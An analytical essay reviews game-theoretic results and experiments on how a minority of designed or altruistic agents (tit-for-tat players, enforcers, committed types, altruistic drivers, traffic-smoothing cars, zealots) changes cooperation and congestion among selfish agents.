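Tit-for-tat is a strategy, whereas the second model of Kreps and colleagues comes closer to a designer who chooses preferences. In it, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" cooperating with a cooperator. For a player who does, a is below 1, but defecting against a defector is still the preferred choice. Kreps and colleagues find an equilibrium in which both sides cooperate until the last few rounds, subject to two conditions.

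For cooperation to occur, each player must think the other might enjoy mutual cooperation. Suppose everybody knows that Row is selfish, and only Column might enjoy mutual cooperation. Row will defect in the last round. Column knows this, so it defects as well, even if it enjoys mutual cooperation. Nothing in the second-to-last round can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The argument works for any preference over the payoffs of a single round, including any altruism weight. A partner known to be selfish therefore never cooperates with a designed altruist when moves are simultaneous and the last round is known.

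A population with hidden designed agents meets this condition because either partner might be designed. Cooperation is then possible but not assured. Even if two players are each certain that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, they are in a stag hunt, and each will defect if they expect the other to defect. If one player might instead be playing tit-for-tat, long-run cooperation occurs in every equilibrium, provided the game is long enough.

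The difference comes from how each type responds to a partner's move. Tit-for-tat responds in a fixed way, so the partner can count on being rewarded for cooperating and punished for defecting. An agent with an altruistic preference chooses its best action anew each round, based on what it expects to happen next. It may forgive a defection because punishing would leave it worse off, or refuse to cooperate because it has become pessimistic. In the halved donation game, no altruism weight produces a conditional cooperator, because the threshold for cooperating is 1/3 whatever the partner does.

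A designer could avoid this by choosing a different kind of preference. Kreps and colleagues note that their first model also works if Row has payoffs that make tit-for-tat its best strategy whatever Column does. Those payoffs have to depend on the pattern of play across rounds, for example on whether Row has copied its partner's last move, so altruism towards the partner's payoff in each round is not enough.

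### The choice of type decides the equilibrium

Fudenberg and Maskin show that the outcome can depend heavily on which rare type the designer picks. In long finite games with two players, the right "crazy" type, however rare, can support almost any outcome that gives both players more than the worst payoff the other could force on them. The simplest version uses an agent that plays its part in the desired outcome until somebody deviates, then switches permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent cooperates until the first defection and then always defects.

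With this unforgiving type at q = 10%, their argument gives an equilibrium of the halved donation game in which selfish players cooperate as long as at least 20 rounds remain. A selfish player who cooperates with n rounds left gets n if its partner is the designed type and at worst −0.5 otherwise, which beats the 1.5 from defecting when

0.1n − 0.45 > 1.5.

This is much shorter than 52 rounds, but the result is weaker because it shows that such an equilibrium exists without ruling out others.

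Fudenberg and Maskin's proof requires more rounds in larger groups. In the four-player public goods game with r = 2, the gains and losses relative to universal free-riding are the same as in the halved donation game: 1 if everyone gives, 1.5 for a lone free-rider and −0.5 for a lone giver. The proof relies only on the case where all the other players are of the designed type. With three other players instead of one, the probability of that case falls from 10% to 0.1%, and the required number of remaining rounds rises from 20 to 2,000. A better proof might need fewer rounds, so this is not evidence that cooperation fails in shorter games.

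The freedom to choose is also a drawback, because a designer could use the same method to support an outcome that heavily favours one player, as long as the other still does better than under the worst punishment. Some types also achieve nothing, such as an agent that always cooperates in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, which gives its selfish partner no reason to cooperate.

### Fairness and the power to punish

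Punishment can also make selfish agents cooperate in a game played only once, if someone wants to punish. An altruist doesn't, because punishing reduces both its own payoff and the other player's. Economists have therefore turned to *inequity aversion*, a dislike of unequal payoffs. In the standard model, an agent subtracts from its own payoff α times the average amount by which the others are ahead of it and β times the average amount by which it is ahead of them. Economists usually assume that an agent minds being behind at least as much as being ahead (α ≥ β).

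This preference makes an agent a good reciprocator. In the game with the two goods, a second mover with β above 1/3 would rather have 20 each than 30 for itself and nothing for the first mover. It also never gives its good to a first mover who kept theirs, because that would leave it with nothing and the first mover with 30.

Without punishment, though, inequity aversion does not reliably sustain cooperation in a public goods game. Let m be a player's return on each unit it contributes (r/n in the earlier notation). A player with m + β below 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If there are more than m(n − 1)/2 such players, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody contributes. In the four-player game, m is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75, so one such player is enough to prevent all contributions.

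Suppose that three fair-minded players with α = 1 and β = 0.6 each contribute 1 and a selfish fourth player contributes nothing. Each contributor earns 1.5, and the free-rider earns 2.5. A contributor values this outcome at about 1.17, which is its payoff minus a third of the gap of 1, because only one of the three others is ahead. If it stopped contributing, it would earn 2, level with the free-rider and ahead of the other two. It values that outcome at 1.6, so it stops contributing. A designer who built three of the four players would therefore get no contributions from any of them, whereas three altruists who put a weight above 1/3 on the others' total payoff would keep contributing.

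Some cooperation can survive if the return m is high, free-riders are few and the contributors don't mind being behind too much. Each contributor j then needs

k / (n − 1) < (m + β_j − 1) / (α_j + β_j),

where k is the number of players who never contribute. Even so, those k players keep free-riding, so the indirect effect on them is zero.

The result reverses when players can see who contributed and punish them afterwards. Suppose that taking 1 away from another player costs the punisher c, which is less than 1. An *enforcer* is a player with m + β of at least 1, which makes it willing to contribute if others do, and with a strong enough dislike of being behind to make it punish free-riders. With only one enforcer, and everybody else purely selfish, the second requirement is

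c < α / ((n − 1)(1 + α)).

In the four-player game, an enforcer with α = 4 therefore punishes if c is below about 0.27. If c = 0.2 and everyone contributes, each player earns 2. A selfish player who stops contributing earns 2.5 at first, but the enforcer then spends 0.25 to take away 1.25, leaving both with 1.25. The selfish player would have earned more by contributing, so one designed agent can keep three selfish ones contributing. With more enforcers, the condition is easier to meet. Enforcers punish more out of envy than kindness, since each in effect puts a negative weight on the payoff of anyone ahead of it.

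If a designer scattered such enforcers at random through a large population that plays in groups of four, and they made up 10% of it, about 27% of ordinary agents would have at least one in their group. All of those ordinary agents could contribute, which would bring cooperation to 34% of the population, with 10 percentage points from the direct effect and 24 from the indirect effect. This assumes that group members know each other's preferences, or at least whether an enforcer is present, and that they settle on the equilibrium with full contribution. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium. The usual argument for expecting full contribution instead is that it is the obvious outcome to aim for, because it is both equal and efficient. Laboratory groups do contribute far more when they can punish.

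### What a reputation is worth to a patient player

A selfish agent that deals with many partners in turn may have even more to gain from imitating a designed one. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study one patient player facing a sequence of opponents who each play once and see all earlier play. The opponents put positive probability on the player being a *commitment type*, which always takes the action the patient player would most like to promise. If the patient player values the future enough, then in any equilibrium it earns at least close to what it would get if it could make that promise credibly.

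Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, gives a short proof that also shows how rare the committed type can be. Consider a seller who chooses high or low effort while a buyer decides whether to trust. The buyer trusts if high effort is at least 50% likely. Whenever a buyer thinks it less likely than that and high effort follows, Bayes' rule more than doubles the probability that later buyers put on the committed type. That probability can't exceed 100%, so starting from 1% it can happen at most six times. A selfish seller who always works hard therefore loses at most six sales to mistrust. In general, the number of periods in which opponents expect the action with a probability below x is at most

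log(prior) / log(x).

If the share of committed sellers is halved, the selfish seller loses about one more sale, whereas halving q in the tit-for-tat model roughly doubles the bound on the closing phase. In the seller model, a very small share of designed agents can be enough, provided every buyer sees the full record.

However, the theorem is about the patient player's payoff and doesn't guarantee that the seller will always work hard. Wolitzky describes a result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson in which buyers see effort only imperfectly. A seller with a strong reputation can then get away with occasional low effort, and these lapses eventually use up the reputation. Reputation can last if there is always a small chance that a new seller has replaced the old one, which suggests that a designer should keep introducing agents instead of relying on a single batch.

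The game also matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who plays only once defects even when certain that the other player will cooperate, so a reputation for cooperating earns nothing. Levine and Fudenberg add a caveat that when players don't move simultaneously, opponents may be unable to tell different strategies apart. For example, a buyer who walks away before the seller has done any work never finds out whether the seller would have worked hard.

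If the opponents are also patient, the guarantee is generally lower than the bound for one-time opponents, according to *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*. Wolitzky gives an example from Cripps and Thomas in which both players get 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and each might be committed to B. When the committed type is rare and both players are very patient, there is still an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing. Persuading a patient partner can take longer than it is worth, so rare committed cooperators don't reliably remove a bad equilibrium even when everyone wants the same thing.

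### Cooperation among strangers

The results differ in what ordinary agents have to see and know.

| Setting | Designed agents | What ordinary agents observe | What they must know about the designed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential dilemma | Reciprocators | The second mover sees the first move | The first mover knows their share |
| Finitely repeated dilemma | Tit-for-tat players | All past moves with one fixed partner | Their share is common knowledge, but not who they are |
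| Public goods with punishment | Inequity-averse enforcers | What each member contributed | Everyone knows the preferences in the group |
| Patient player, one-time opponents | Committed types | Everything the patient player has done | Opponents believe that they may exist |
| Anonymous random matching | None in the basic model | Only what happened in their own matches | Everyone knows that all players are rational |

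In a large, anonymous population, a defector can move on to a new partner who knows nothing about it. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains how selfish agents can still cooperate in such a population using a strategy that Kandori proposed in 1992. Everyone starts by cooperating. Any agent that experiences a defection, including its own, defects against all later partners. Those partners then do the same, and defection spreads until it reaches the agent that started it. For a patient enough agent, this future loss outweighs the gain from one defection.

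It is difficult to get victims of defection to spread it by defecting themselves. Someone who meets a defector in the first round will think that very few people are defecting so far, and may prefer to keep cooperating to slow the spread. Kandori's solution works if players lose enough by cooperating with a defector, but the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. Under this solution, a single defection also ends cooperation permanently.

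Ellison solved much of this in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round, a public random signal can trigger an amnesty, after which everybody cooperates again. Ellison sets the chance of an amnesty so that an agent is just willing to cooperate when nobody is infected. When others are infected, one more infection makes less difference, so the agent is willing to punish. Patient agents can do without the signal by treating the game as several separate games played in turn. With the signal, cooperation also survives small random mistakes.

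Agents that defect on purpose are a bigger problem than mistakes. If an amnesty follows a mistake, an agent can expect nearly everyone to cooperate again. But if some agents always defect, an agent that has met them may conclude that they are common and see no point in cooperating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that cooperation in the anonymous repeated prisoner's dilemma is impossible when players may be committed to a single action, given a smoothness condition on how many such players there are.

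Identifying people helps sustain cooperation in some cases but not others. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) shows that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with their behaviour. However, Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (2023) finds that large populations cannot sustain voluntary public goods when some members never contribute, even if the others can reward contributors with money.

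Unconditional cooperators could also weaken community enforcement. They don't respond to defection by defecting themselves, so a defection against one of them goes unpunished and the punishment that deters selfish agents spreads more slowly. A designer would do better with agents that punish even when a selfish victim would prefer not to, although none of these papers calculates what share of such agents would be enough.

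## Traffic and congestion: theorems and road tests

Reputation and punishment play little part on a busy road, where drivers rarely meet the same people twice. Drivers affect each other by adding to each other's delays. In a *routing game*, a very large number of drivers travel from the same origin to the same destination. Each picks a route, and a road takes longer to travel the more traffic it carries. The drivers as a group do better when their total travel time is lower. Selfish drivers take whichever route is fastest for them, so in equilibrium all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route is faster.

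An altruistic driver also counts the delay it causes. If a road with load x takes ℓ(x), an extra car adds ℓ′(x) to the time of everyone on it, so a driver with altruism weight w compares roads by

ℓ(x) + w × xℓ′(x).

At w = 1, this is the road's marginal cost, the rate at which total cost rises as cars join the road. The altruists in the theorems below have this weight.

In *Stackelberg routing*, a planner controls a share p of the traffic and routes it first, anticipating how the remaining drivers will selfishly respond. An altruist chooses a route based on current traffic, without considering who will fill the space it leaves. The two often choose the same routes on simple networks, but on others the difference matters a great deal.

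### Two roads to the same place

Suppose one unit of traffic can take either of two roads. The travel time on road A equals the share of traffic using it, so it is 1 if everyone uses the road and 0.5 if half do. Road B always takes 1. Selfish drivers all use A because it is never slower than B, and the total travel time is 1. The best split puts half the traffic on each road and reduces the total to 0.75.

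If 10% of the drivers are altruists and take B, the total travel time is 0.9² + 0.1 = 0.91. They don't need to be very altruistic. With a load of 0.9 on A, a driver with weight w counts 0.9 for its own travel time and 0.9w for the delay it adds for others, so it prefers B once w exceeds 1/9. The altruists also don't need to reach a threshold share. If their share is p, the total travel time is 1 − p + p², which falls until they make up half the traffic and the total is optimal. Each additional altruist reduces it by less than the one before.

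The ordinary drivers stay on A throughout, so the indirect effect on their choices is zero, although they arrive 10% sooner. Nobody is worse off than when everyone was selfish, since the altruists' trip still takes 1, but the altruists give up the 0.1 they could save by returning to A.

How much a small share of drivers can achieve depends on how sharply the travel time on A rises with its load. If the travel time is the load raised to the 20th power, selfish drivers still all use A, and each trip still takes 1. Moving 10% of them to B cuts the travel time on A to 0.12 and the total travel time to 0.21, close to the optimum of 0.18.

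If A is the first version again but B takes 0.8, selfish drivers split 80% on A and 20% on B, and everyone takes 0.8. The best split has only 40% on A and an average travel time of 0.64. If a designer replaces a random tenth of the drivers with altruists who take B, the load on A drops to 72% at first. A is then the faster road, so ordinary drivers making up 8% of the traffic move from B to A. A carries 80% again, and the average travel time is still 0.8.

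The same offsetting occurred in hawk-dove. It continues until no ordinary drivers are left on B, which happens when designed drivers make up 20% of the total. Above 20%, A stays below its old load. The total cost is 0.73 at 30% and reaches the optimum at 60%.

### What a controlled share guarantees

The 20% threshold is an instance of a general result in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism* (Sharma and Williamson, 2009), which covers parallel roads from origin to destination with delays that are linear in the load. Some roads carry less traffic in the selfish equilibrium than in the optimum. To reduce total delay, a planner must control a larger share of the traffic than the selfish equilibrium puts on the least used of these roads. B is the only such road in both examples, and its selfish load is 0 in the first and 20% in the second. There is no threshold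 if the optimum uses a road that selfish drivers leave empty.

Reaching the optimum itself takes a larger share, 50% in the first example and 60% in the second. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) credit Korilis, Lazar and Orda (1997) with finding necessary and sufficient conditions for a planner to achieve this in a somewhat different model. Hoefer studies games where each driver is large enough to matter individually, and looks for the smallest number of altruists that makes an optimal traffic pattern stable. He gives constructive answers for some cases and proves that others are computationally hard.

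A planner with less than that share may still want to know how bad the outcome can get. Roughgarden (2004) analysed a strategy called *largest latency first*, in which the planner works out the optimal traffic pattern and assigns the controlled cars to its slowest routes first, because selfish drivers would avoid them. The table gives his bounds for parallel roads and Swamy's later bound for series-parallel networks, all as Bonifaci and colleagues report them. A network is *series-parallel* if it is a single road or consists of smaller series-parallel networks joined end to end or side by side.

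| Network | Delays | Total cost divided by the optimum, at most | At p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | Linear | 4/(3 + p) | 1.29 |
| Parallel roads | Any | 1/p | 10 |
| Series-parallel | Any | 1 + 1/p | 11 |
| Any | Any | No bound that holds for all network sizes | None |

With no control, the first bound is 4/3. Researchers call this worst-case ratio between the selfish equilibrium and the optimum the *price of anarchy*. With arbitrary delays it is infinite even on parallel roads, so a guarantee of at most ten times the optimum is an improvement, though still a weak guarantee.

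A better bound does not mean every network improves. In the second example, selfish routing takes 0.8/0.64 = 1.25 times as long as the optimum. This is already within the 10% bound of 1.29, and controlling 10% of the traffic changes nothing. At 20% the bound falls to exactly 1.25, so the example is the worst case for a planner with 20% of the traffic, and routing those cars differently would not help.

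Less careful routing does raise the threshold. A simpler strategy, SCALE, spreads the controlled cars over all routes in the optimal proportions. In the second example, it sends 40% of them to A, where selfish drivers would have gone anyway, so the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. Roughgarden showed that computing the best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel roads with linear delays, so no known method is fast on every large network.

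The last row of the table is the main result of Bonifaci and colleagues. For any controlled share short of all the traffic, they construct networks with a single origin and destination where no strategy keeps total delay within a fixed multiple of the optimum. The multiple grows with the size of the network. These networks need special delay functions. If delays are linear, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 on networks of any size, even if nobody controls any of the traffic.

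They also give a positive result for general networks. A planner who controls a share p of the traffic can keep total travel time below the optimum for the same network carrying 1 + √(1 − p) times as much traffic. This factor is 2 without control and about 1.95 when the planner controls 10% of the traffic, so by this measure controlling a small share achieves very little.

The same negative result applies to altruists, since a planner could copy anything they do. Chen and Kempe, whose work Bonifaci and colleagues discuss, gave every driver the same altruism level β, on a scale where 0 is selfish and 1 is fully altruistic. Total travel time is then at most 1/β times the optimum on any network, under a mild condition on delays. Making every driver slightly altruistic, with β = 0.1, would therefore guarantee at most ten times the optimum, while making 90% of drivers fully altruistic and leaving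 10% selfish would give no guarantee.

### When altruists take the long way for nothing

A planner who knows the network can never do harm, because sending the controlled cars where selfish drivers would have gone is always an option. Altruists can do harm, and on a road network it takes only three roads. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, gives a family of examples, of which this is the linear case:

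- The slow road always takes 2.
- The middle road takes twice its load.
- The restricted road always takes 1, and the designed cars are not allowed on it.

Half the cars have designed preferences. If those preferences are selfish, the designed cars use the middle road, the ordinary cars use the restricted road, and every trip takes 1 unit of time. If they are altruistic, a designed car on the middle road counts its own time of 1 plus 1 for the delay it causes, so the slow road, which takes 2, is just as attractive. Suppose all the designed cars move there. Ordinary drivers from the restricted road then fill the space they left until the middle road takes 1 again. The altruists now take 2 and the ordinary drivers still take 1, so total travel time rises from 1 to 1.5.

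The result doesn't depend on the tie. If the slow road takes 1.9, the altruists strictly prefer it and the total travel time is 1.45. Offsetting was harmless in the two-road example because A and B were equally fast. Here the altruists move to a much slower road, and the people who take their place gain nothing.

Brown proves that no series-parallel network does worse than these examples. If delays are polynomials of degree d and altruists are a share p of the traffic, the total cost can exceed the all-selfish cost by at most a fraction

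d × p if p is at most 1/2, and d × (1 − p) if it is larger.

The worst case is therefore a population that is exactly half altruistic. Its total delay can be up to 1.5 times that of an all-selfish population when delays are linear, and up to three times when they are polynomials of degree 4. The harm falls to zero as the altruistic share approaches 0 or 1.

The formula is fairly reassuring for a small minority, since a designed share of 10% can raise total delay by at most 10% with linear delays and 40% with delays of degree 4. Brown's title refers to worst cases, where the greatest harm from partial altruism (1.5 for linear delays) exceeds the price of anarchy (4/3). It doesn't mean that partial altruism is usually worse than selfishness. With linear delays, the worst case for partial altruism exceeds the price of anarchy only when altruists make up between one third and two thirds of the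 traffic. For a 10% share to exceed it, Brown's formulas imply that the delay functions would need a degree of about 8,000, which no real road has.

The examples depend on keeping the designed cars off one road. This could happen if a city banned automated cars from certain streets, or if their maker confined them to streets it had mapped. But harm can occur even with equal access. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, describe a trip on which one forbidden turn is enough to cause it.

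Drivers make a trip in two stages and choose between two roads in each. Travel time on the congestible road equals the amount of traffic on it, while the fixed road always takes 1. A direct road bypasses both stages and always takes 3. A driver may not take the fixed road in both stages. Two units of traffic make the trip. If everyone is selfish, half the traffic takes the congestible road in the first stage and the other half takes it in the second. Each driver's trip then takes 2, for a total travel time of 4.

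Suppose one unit of traffic is altruistic. Each altruist adds the 1 of delay it causes others on a congestible road to its own travel time of 2, which makes its route equal to the direct road at 3. If the altruists all take the direct road, the selfish drivers use the congestible road in both stages, fill both to the old level and still take 2. The total rises from 4 to 2 + 3 = 5. Without the turn restriction, the altruists could have taken the two fixed roads, which would take only 2 and delay nobody, so the total would have stayed at 4.

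Hill and Brown prove that increasing the share of altruistic drivers on a series-parallel network never raises total cost, however small that share is. The theorem covers polynomial delays with non-negative coefficients. It requires that altruistic and selfish drivers have access to the same routes and that every route the roads physically allow is open. It does not guarantee an improvement, and in the two-road example with B at 0.8, which meets both route conditions, total cost does not fall as the altruistic share rises to 20%.

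The simplest network on which altruists can't increase congestion is a set of parallel roads that everybody can use. On networks that aren't series-parallel, altruists can increase congestion even when everyone may use every route. The standard example is the network from Braess's paradox, in which adding a road across the middle to connect two separate routes makes everyone's trip longer.

Research on tolls suggests that choosing a better altruism weight won't avoid the danger on every network. A toll equal to the delay a driver causes gives a selfish driver the same reasons as an altruist, and drivers who ignore tolls behave like ordinary ones. In *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, Brown and Marden (2019) consider tolls that depend only on local conditions. They assume that drivers differ in how much they care about money and that the planner doesn't know by how much. If the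 networks are complex enough and the drivers diverse enough, any such scheme that improves one network must worsen another. Parallel roads are again the exception, and Brown and Marden identify all the toll schemes that are safe there. A designer who knows the actual network is better off, because they can use the planner's option of leaving the cars where they were.

### Smoothing traffic on a track and a motorway

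The best-known road tests concern a different kind of congestion, stop-and-go waves. In dense traffic, when one driver slows slightly, each driver behind brakes a little harder than the one ahead, and after a dozen cars somebody has to stop. These waves can form without an accident, junction or lane change.

Stern and colleagues (2018), in *Dissipation of Stop-and-Go Waves via Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, reproduced stop-and-go waves on a circular track 260 metres round. A little over 20 cars drove in single file, all but one under ordinary human control, and waves appeared on their own. The researchers then switched on a controller in the remaining car. It drove close to the average speed of the traffic and let the gap in front of it absorb the fluctuations, instead of closing every gap and braking again. The waves died down, fuel consumption across all the cars fell by roughly 40%,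 and traffic flow rose by about 14%.

About 5% of the agents were designed, and this time the indirect effect was large. The human drivers braked less and drove more steadily, though nobody had changed their preferences or told them to cooperate. They still followed the car in front, which was now moving smoothly.

The track was also ideal for the controlled car because nobody could overtake it, change lanes, leave or join, so it governed the speed of everyone behind it. On a motorway, other drivers can cut into the gap that a smoothing car leaves, and if it drops back to restore the gap, more may cut in.

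A consortium called CIRCLES tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. It put 100 cars with modified cruise control into the morning rush hour, where they were a small part of the traffic, and roadside cameras recorded the vehicles around them. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), an account by members of the Berkeley team, reports a trend of 15 to 20% lower energy use around the controlled cars. The closer drivers were behind a controlled car, the less fuel they appeared to use.

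The motorway test provides weaker evidence than the track experiment. The researchers estimated energy use from video, and they could not rerun the same rush hour without the controlled cars. The estimated saving also applies only to traffic near those cars, not to the whole motorway. But unlike the track experiment, the test included lane changes and real commuters, and smoothing still seems to have worked to some extent.

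Neither test is much evidence about altruistic routing. A car that smooths traffic stays on its route, gives up very little, and saves fuel by braking less. The drivers behind it also benefit from steady driving, so they have no reason to undo its effect. But a car that takes a slower road to relieve a faster one leaves space that selfish drivers want to fill. In the two-road example, sending 5% of drivers down road B would reduce total travel time by almost 5% if B took 1, but by nothing if B took 0.8. A smoothing experiment could not show which case applied.

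## Evolutionary models with unconditional cooperators

In evolutionary models, ordinary agents copy each other, and tend to copy those who earn more, instead of working out a best reply. A designed agent can therefore influence them both by changing their payoffs and by being copied. In the one-shot donation game it could only change their payoffs, and no ordinary agent followed its example.

The designed agents here are unconditional cooperators, so the results apply only to those altruists who would cooperate whatever the others did.

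### Two ways to copy

In the *Moran process*, one agent at a time drops its behaviour and takes over that of another agent, which the model draws at random from the whole population. The chance of drawing a particular agent is proportional to its *fitness*,

1 − w + w × payoff.

Here w (unrelated to the altruism weight) is the *selection intensity*, or how strongly payoffs affect whose behaviour spreads. At w = 0 payoffs have no effect. At w = 1, if one agent earns twice as much as another, ordinary agents copy it twice as often. Designed agents never change their behaviour, but others can copy them.

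Under the *pairwise comparison rule*, or Fermi rule, an agent compares its payoff with that of one other agent and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the other agent's payoff minus its own, and β is the selection intensity. If the other agent earns 0.5 more, the probability is 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 10. If it earns 0.5 less, the probability is 38% at β = 1 and under 1% at β = 10.

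When payoffs make no difference, even a tiny designed minority eventually converts everyone. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) identifies this case as the *voter model*, in which people adopt the opinion of someone they happen to meet. Ordinary agents drift between cooperating and defecting, but the designed agents always cooperate, so the drift can only end in full cooperation. This can take a while. In Masuda's model below, a designed share of 10% halves the number of defectors each time the ordinary agents have updated about seven times. With a share of 1%, each halving takes about 70 updates.

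Cooperation has no special advantage here, since a few stubborn defectors would convert everyone just as surely as a few stubborn cooperators would. If a population contains both, the ordinary agents split between cooperation and defection in the same proportion as the stubborn ones.

### How much selection can full cooperation survive?

In *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, Masuda (2012) works out when designed agents can convert everyone to cooperation even though defection earns a higher payoff. The model has a very large population in which everybody plays everybody, with payoffs R = 1, S = P = 0 and T above 1. There are y designed agents for each ordinary agent, so the designed share of the population is y/(1 + y).

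Suppose nearly all ordinary agents already cooperate. A cooperator then earns 1 and has a fitness of 1, while one of the few remaining defectors earns T and has a fitness of 1 − w + wT. For each ordinary agent there are 1 + y cooperators to copy, because the designed agents count as models too. But only the ordinary cooperators can switch to defection. The flow towards cooperation is therefore proportional to 1 + y and the flow away from it to 1 − w + wT. The last defectors disappear if the first is at least as large, which gives

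T ≤ 1 + y/w.

Masuda shows that in this game the population then has no other resting point, so it reaches full cooperation from any starting point.

When y = 0.1 (a designed share of 9%), T = 1.5 and w = 0.1, the right-hand side is 2 and everyone cooperates. The direct effect is 9% of the population and the indirect effect is the other 91%. At w = 1, the right-hand side is only 1.1 and 20% of ordinary agents cooperate. Total cooperation is 27%, of which 18 percentage points are indirect. Masuda gets nearly the same results when the designed agents force themselves to cooperate at only 90% of updates and copy like everyone else at the rest.

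### Why a later paper finds almost no effect

Cardillo and Masuda (2020), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, report that under strong selection unconditional cooperators achieve very little in a prisoner's dilemma. They use the Fermi rule, and the payoffs they list are R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0, which is the halved donation game. A defector always earns 0.5 more than a cooperator in this game, and their equation then has a simple solution. Each designed agent sustains

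1 / (e^(0.5β) − 1)

ordinary cooperators, until there are no ordinary defectors left. That is about 1.5 at β = 1. At β = 10 it takes about 147 designed agents to sustain one ordinary cooperator.

The two papers use different scales for selection, and the table compares them at T = 1.5. The second column shows how many times more likely a cooperator is to switch to defection than a defector is to switch to cooperation when the two meet in a population that nearly always cooperates. The last two columns assume that designed agents make up 9% of the population.

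| Rule and intensity | Advantage of defection | Designed share for full cooperation | Ordinary cooperators, S = 0 | Ordinary cooperators, S = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moran, w = 0.1 | 1.05 | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Moran, w = 1 | 1.5 | 33% | 20% | Undefined (fitness can be negative) |
| Fermi, β = 1 | 1.65 | 39% | 40% | 15% |
| Fermi, β = 10 | 148 | 99% | 8% | 0.07% |

By this measure, Masuda's strongest selection is weaker than the weakest in the later paper, so the results don't conflict. The sucker's payoff also matters, because a cooperator in Masuda's version of the dilemma loses nothing by meeting a defector, which makes cooperation much easier to sustain while it is rare.

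Under the Moran process, the critical mass in the prisoner's dilemma varies with selection intensity. With T = 1.5, Masuda's condition puts it at y = w/2, which is at most about 0.25 for the intensities Cardillo and Masuda plot. The critical mass of 0.3 that they report for every game and any selection intensity therefore can't be a fixed threshold. It is sufficient in each of these cases, but usually more than is needed.

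In hawk-dove, selection intensity determines whether designed agents raise or lower cooperation among ordinary agents. Both papers study the game with R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0, in which half the population cooperates without designed agents. With a designed share of 20%, their equations imply that all ordinary agents cooperate at w = 0.1, about 75% at w = 1 or β = 1, and only 43% at β = 10. If ordinary agents played best replies, 37.5% would cooperate. Under strong selection, agents copy defectors because defecting against the extra cooperators gives a higher payoff. Under weak selection, they mostly copy whatever is common, and the designed agents make cooperation more common.

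### Three thresholds for one stag hunt

The stag hunt is the game in which Cardillo and Masuda find a clear tipping threshold, but they report three different values for it. In their simulation of 10,000 agents at β = 10, the share of agents who cooperate jumps from almost zero to 100% at a threshold of about 0.15. In their analysis of an infinite population, the threshold is about 0.4 at β = 10 and 0.08 at β = 1.

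Part of the discrepancy is a matter of units. The simulation counts designed agents as a share of everyone, while the equations count them per ordinary agent. Converted to shares of everyone, 0.4 is 29% and 0.08 is 7%. (With the payoffs they list for the stag hunt, R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 0.5 and P = 0, their equation gives slightly less, about 27% and 6%.)

The threshold is still 15% in the simulation, compared with 27 to 29% in the analysis at the same β. The simulated agents collect their payoffs from only about ten random meetings per round, so chance obscures the difference between hunting and gathering. This has much the same effect as weaker selection, which lowers the threshold. The paper also doesn't say which payoffs this simulation used, and different payoffs would change the threshold.

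All of these figures are well below the 50% that best-replying agents would require in the same game. When agents sometimes copy a hunter with a lower payoff, a few ordinary agents start hunting while it is still the worse choice. They bring the population closer to the point where hunting has the higher payoff, and from there the rest switch to hunting. At β = 100, such copying is so rare that Cardillo and Masuda no longer see a critical mass effect. The population stays with whichever behaviour it started near, although designed agents still make it easier to start near hunting.

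### Networks with hubs

In the models so far, every agent could meet and copy every other agent. Cardillo and Masuda also place 1,000 agents on three types of network, where each agent has six neighbours on average. They choose the designed agents at random and start all the others as defectors. In two of the network types, agents have equal or similar numbers of neighbours. In the third, a few *hubs* have far more than the rest.

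In the prisoner's dilemma at β = 10, designed agents achieve almost nothing in a well-mixed population, but on the network with hubs, ordinary agents begin to cooperate in large numbers once the designed share passes about 25%. (The text gives S = 0.5 for this simulation, which would make it hawk-dove, so a minus sign is probably missing.) In hawk-dove, cooperation on this network is almost full without any designed agents, and adding them reduces cooperation among the others. In the stag hunt, the shift to cooperation takes a slightly smaller designed share than in a well-mixed population.

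The result for the prisoner's dilemma depends on how the model calculates payoffs. Agents copy neighbours with high total earnings, and hubs play many more games than other agents, so a cooperating hub among cooperators looks successful even next to a defector who earns more per game. When Cardillo and Masuda divide each agent's earnings by its number of neighbours, most of the advantage of hubs disappears. A designer therefore needs to know whether ordinary agents see totals or averages. Even in the favourable case, a quarter of the population is not a small minority.

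*Coordination of network heterogeneity and individual preferences promotes collective fairness* (2025) notes that experiments with people had not confirmed the prediction that uneven networks promote cooperation and fairness. The hub result may therefore reflect the copying rule more than the behavior of human groups.

### How strongly people follow payoffs

Much depends on selection intensity, which Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) measured in humans in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*. They had 400 students play a prisoner's dilemma for money in groups of 16 for 25 rounds. Each student had four neighbours and saw after each round what they had chosen and earned. The payoffs were €0.30 for R, €0 for S, €0.40 for T and €0.10 for P. Subtracting 0.10 and dividing by 0.20 gives exactly the prisoner's dilemma that Cardillo and Masuda study.

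Fitting the Fermi rule to the students' choices gave β = 1.20 ± 0.25. If the payoff gaps are in euros, like the payoffs, this β is about 1 in Cardillo and Masuda's units, because a gap of one unit per game is worth €0.80 over four games.

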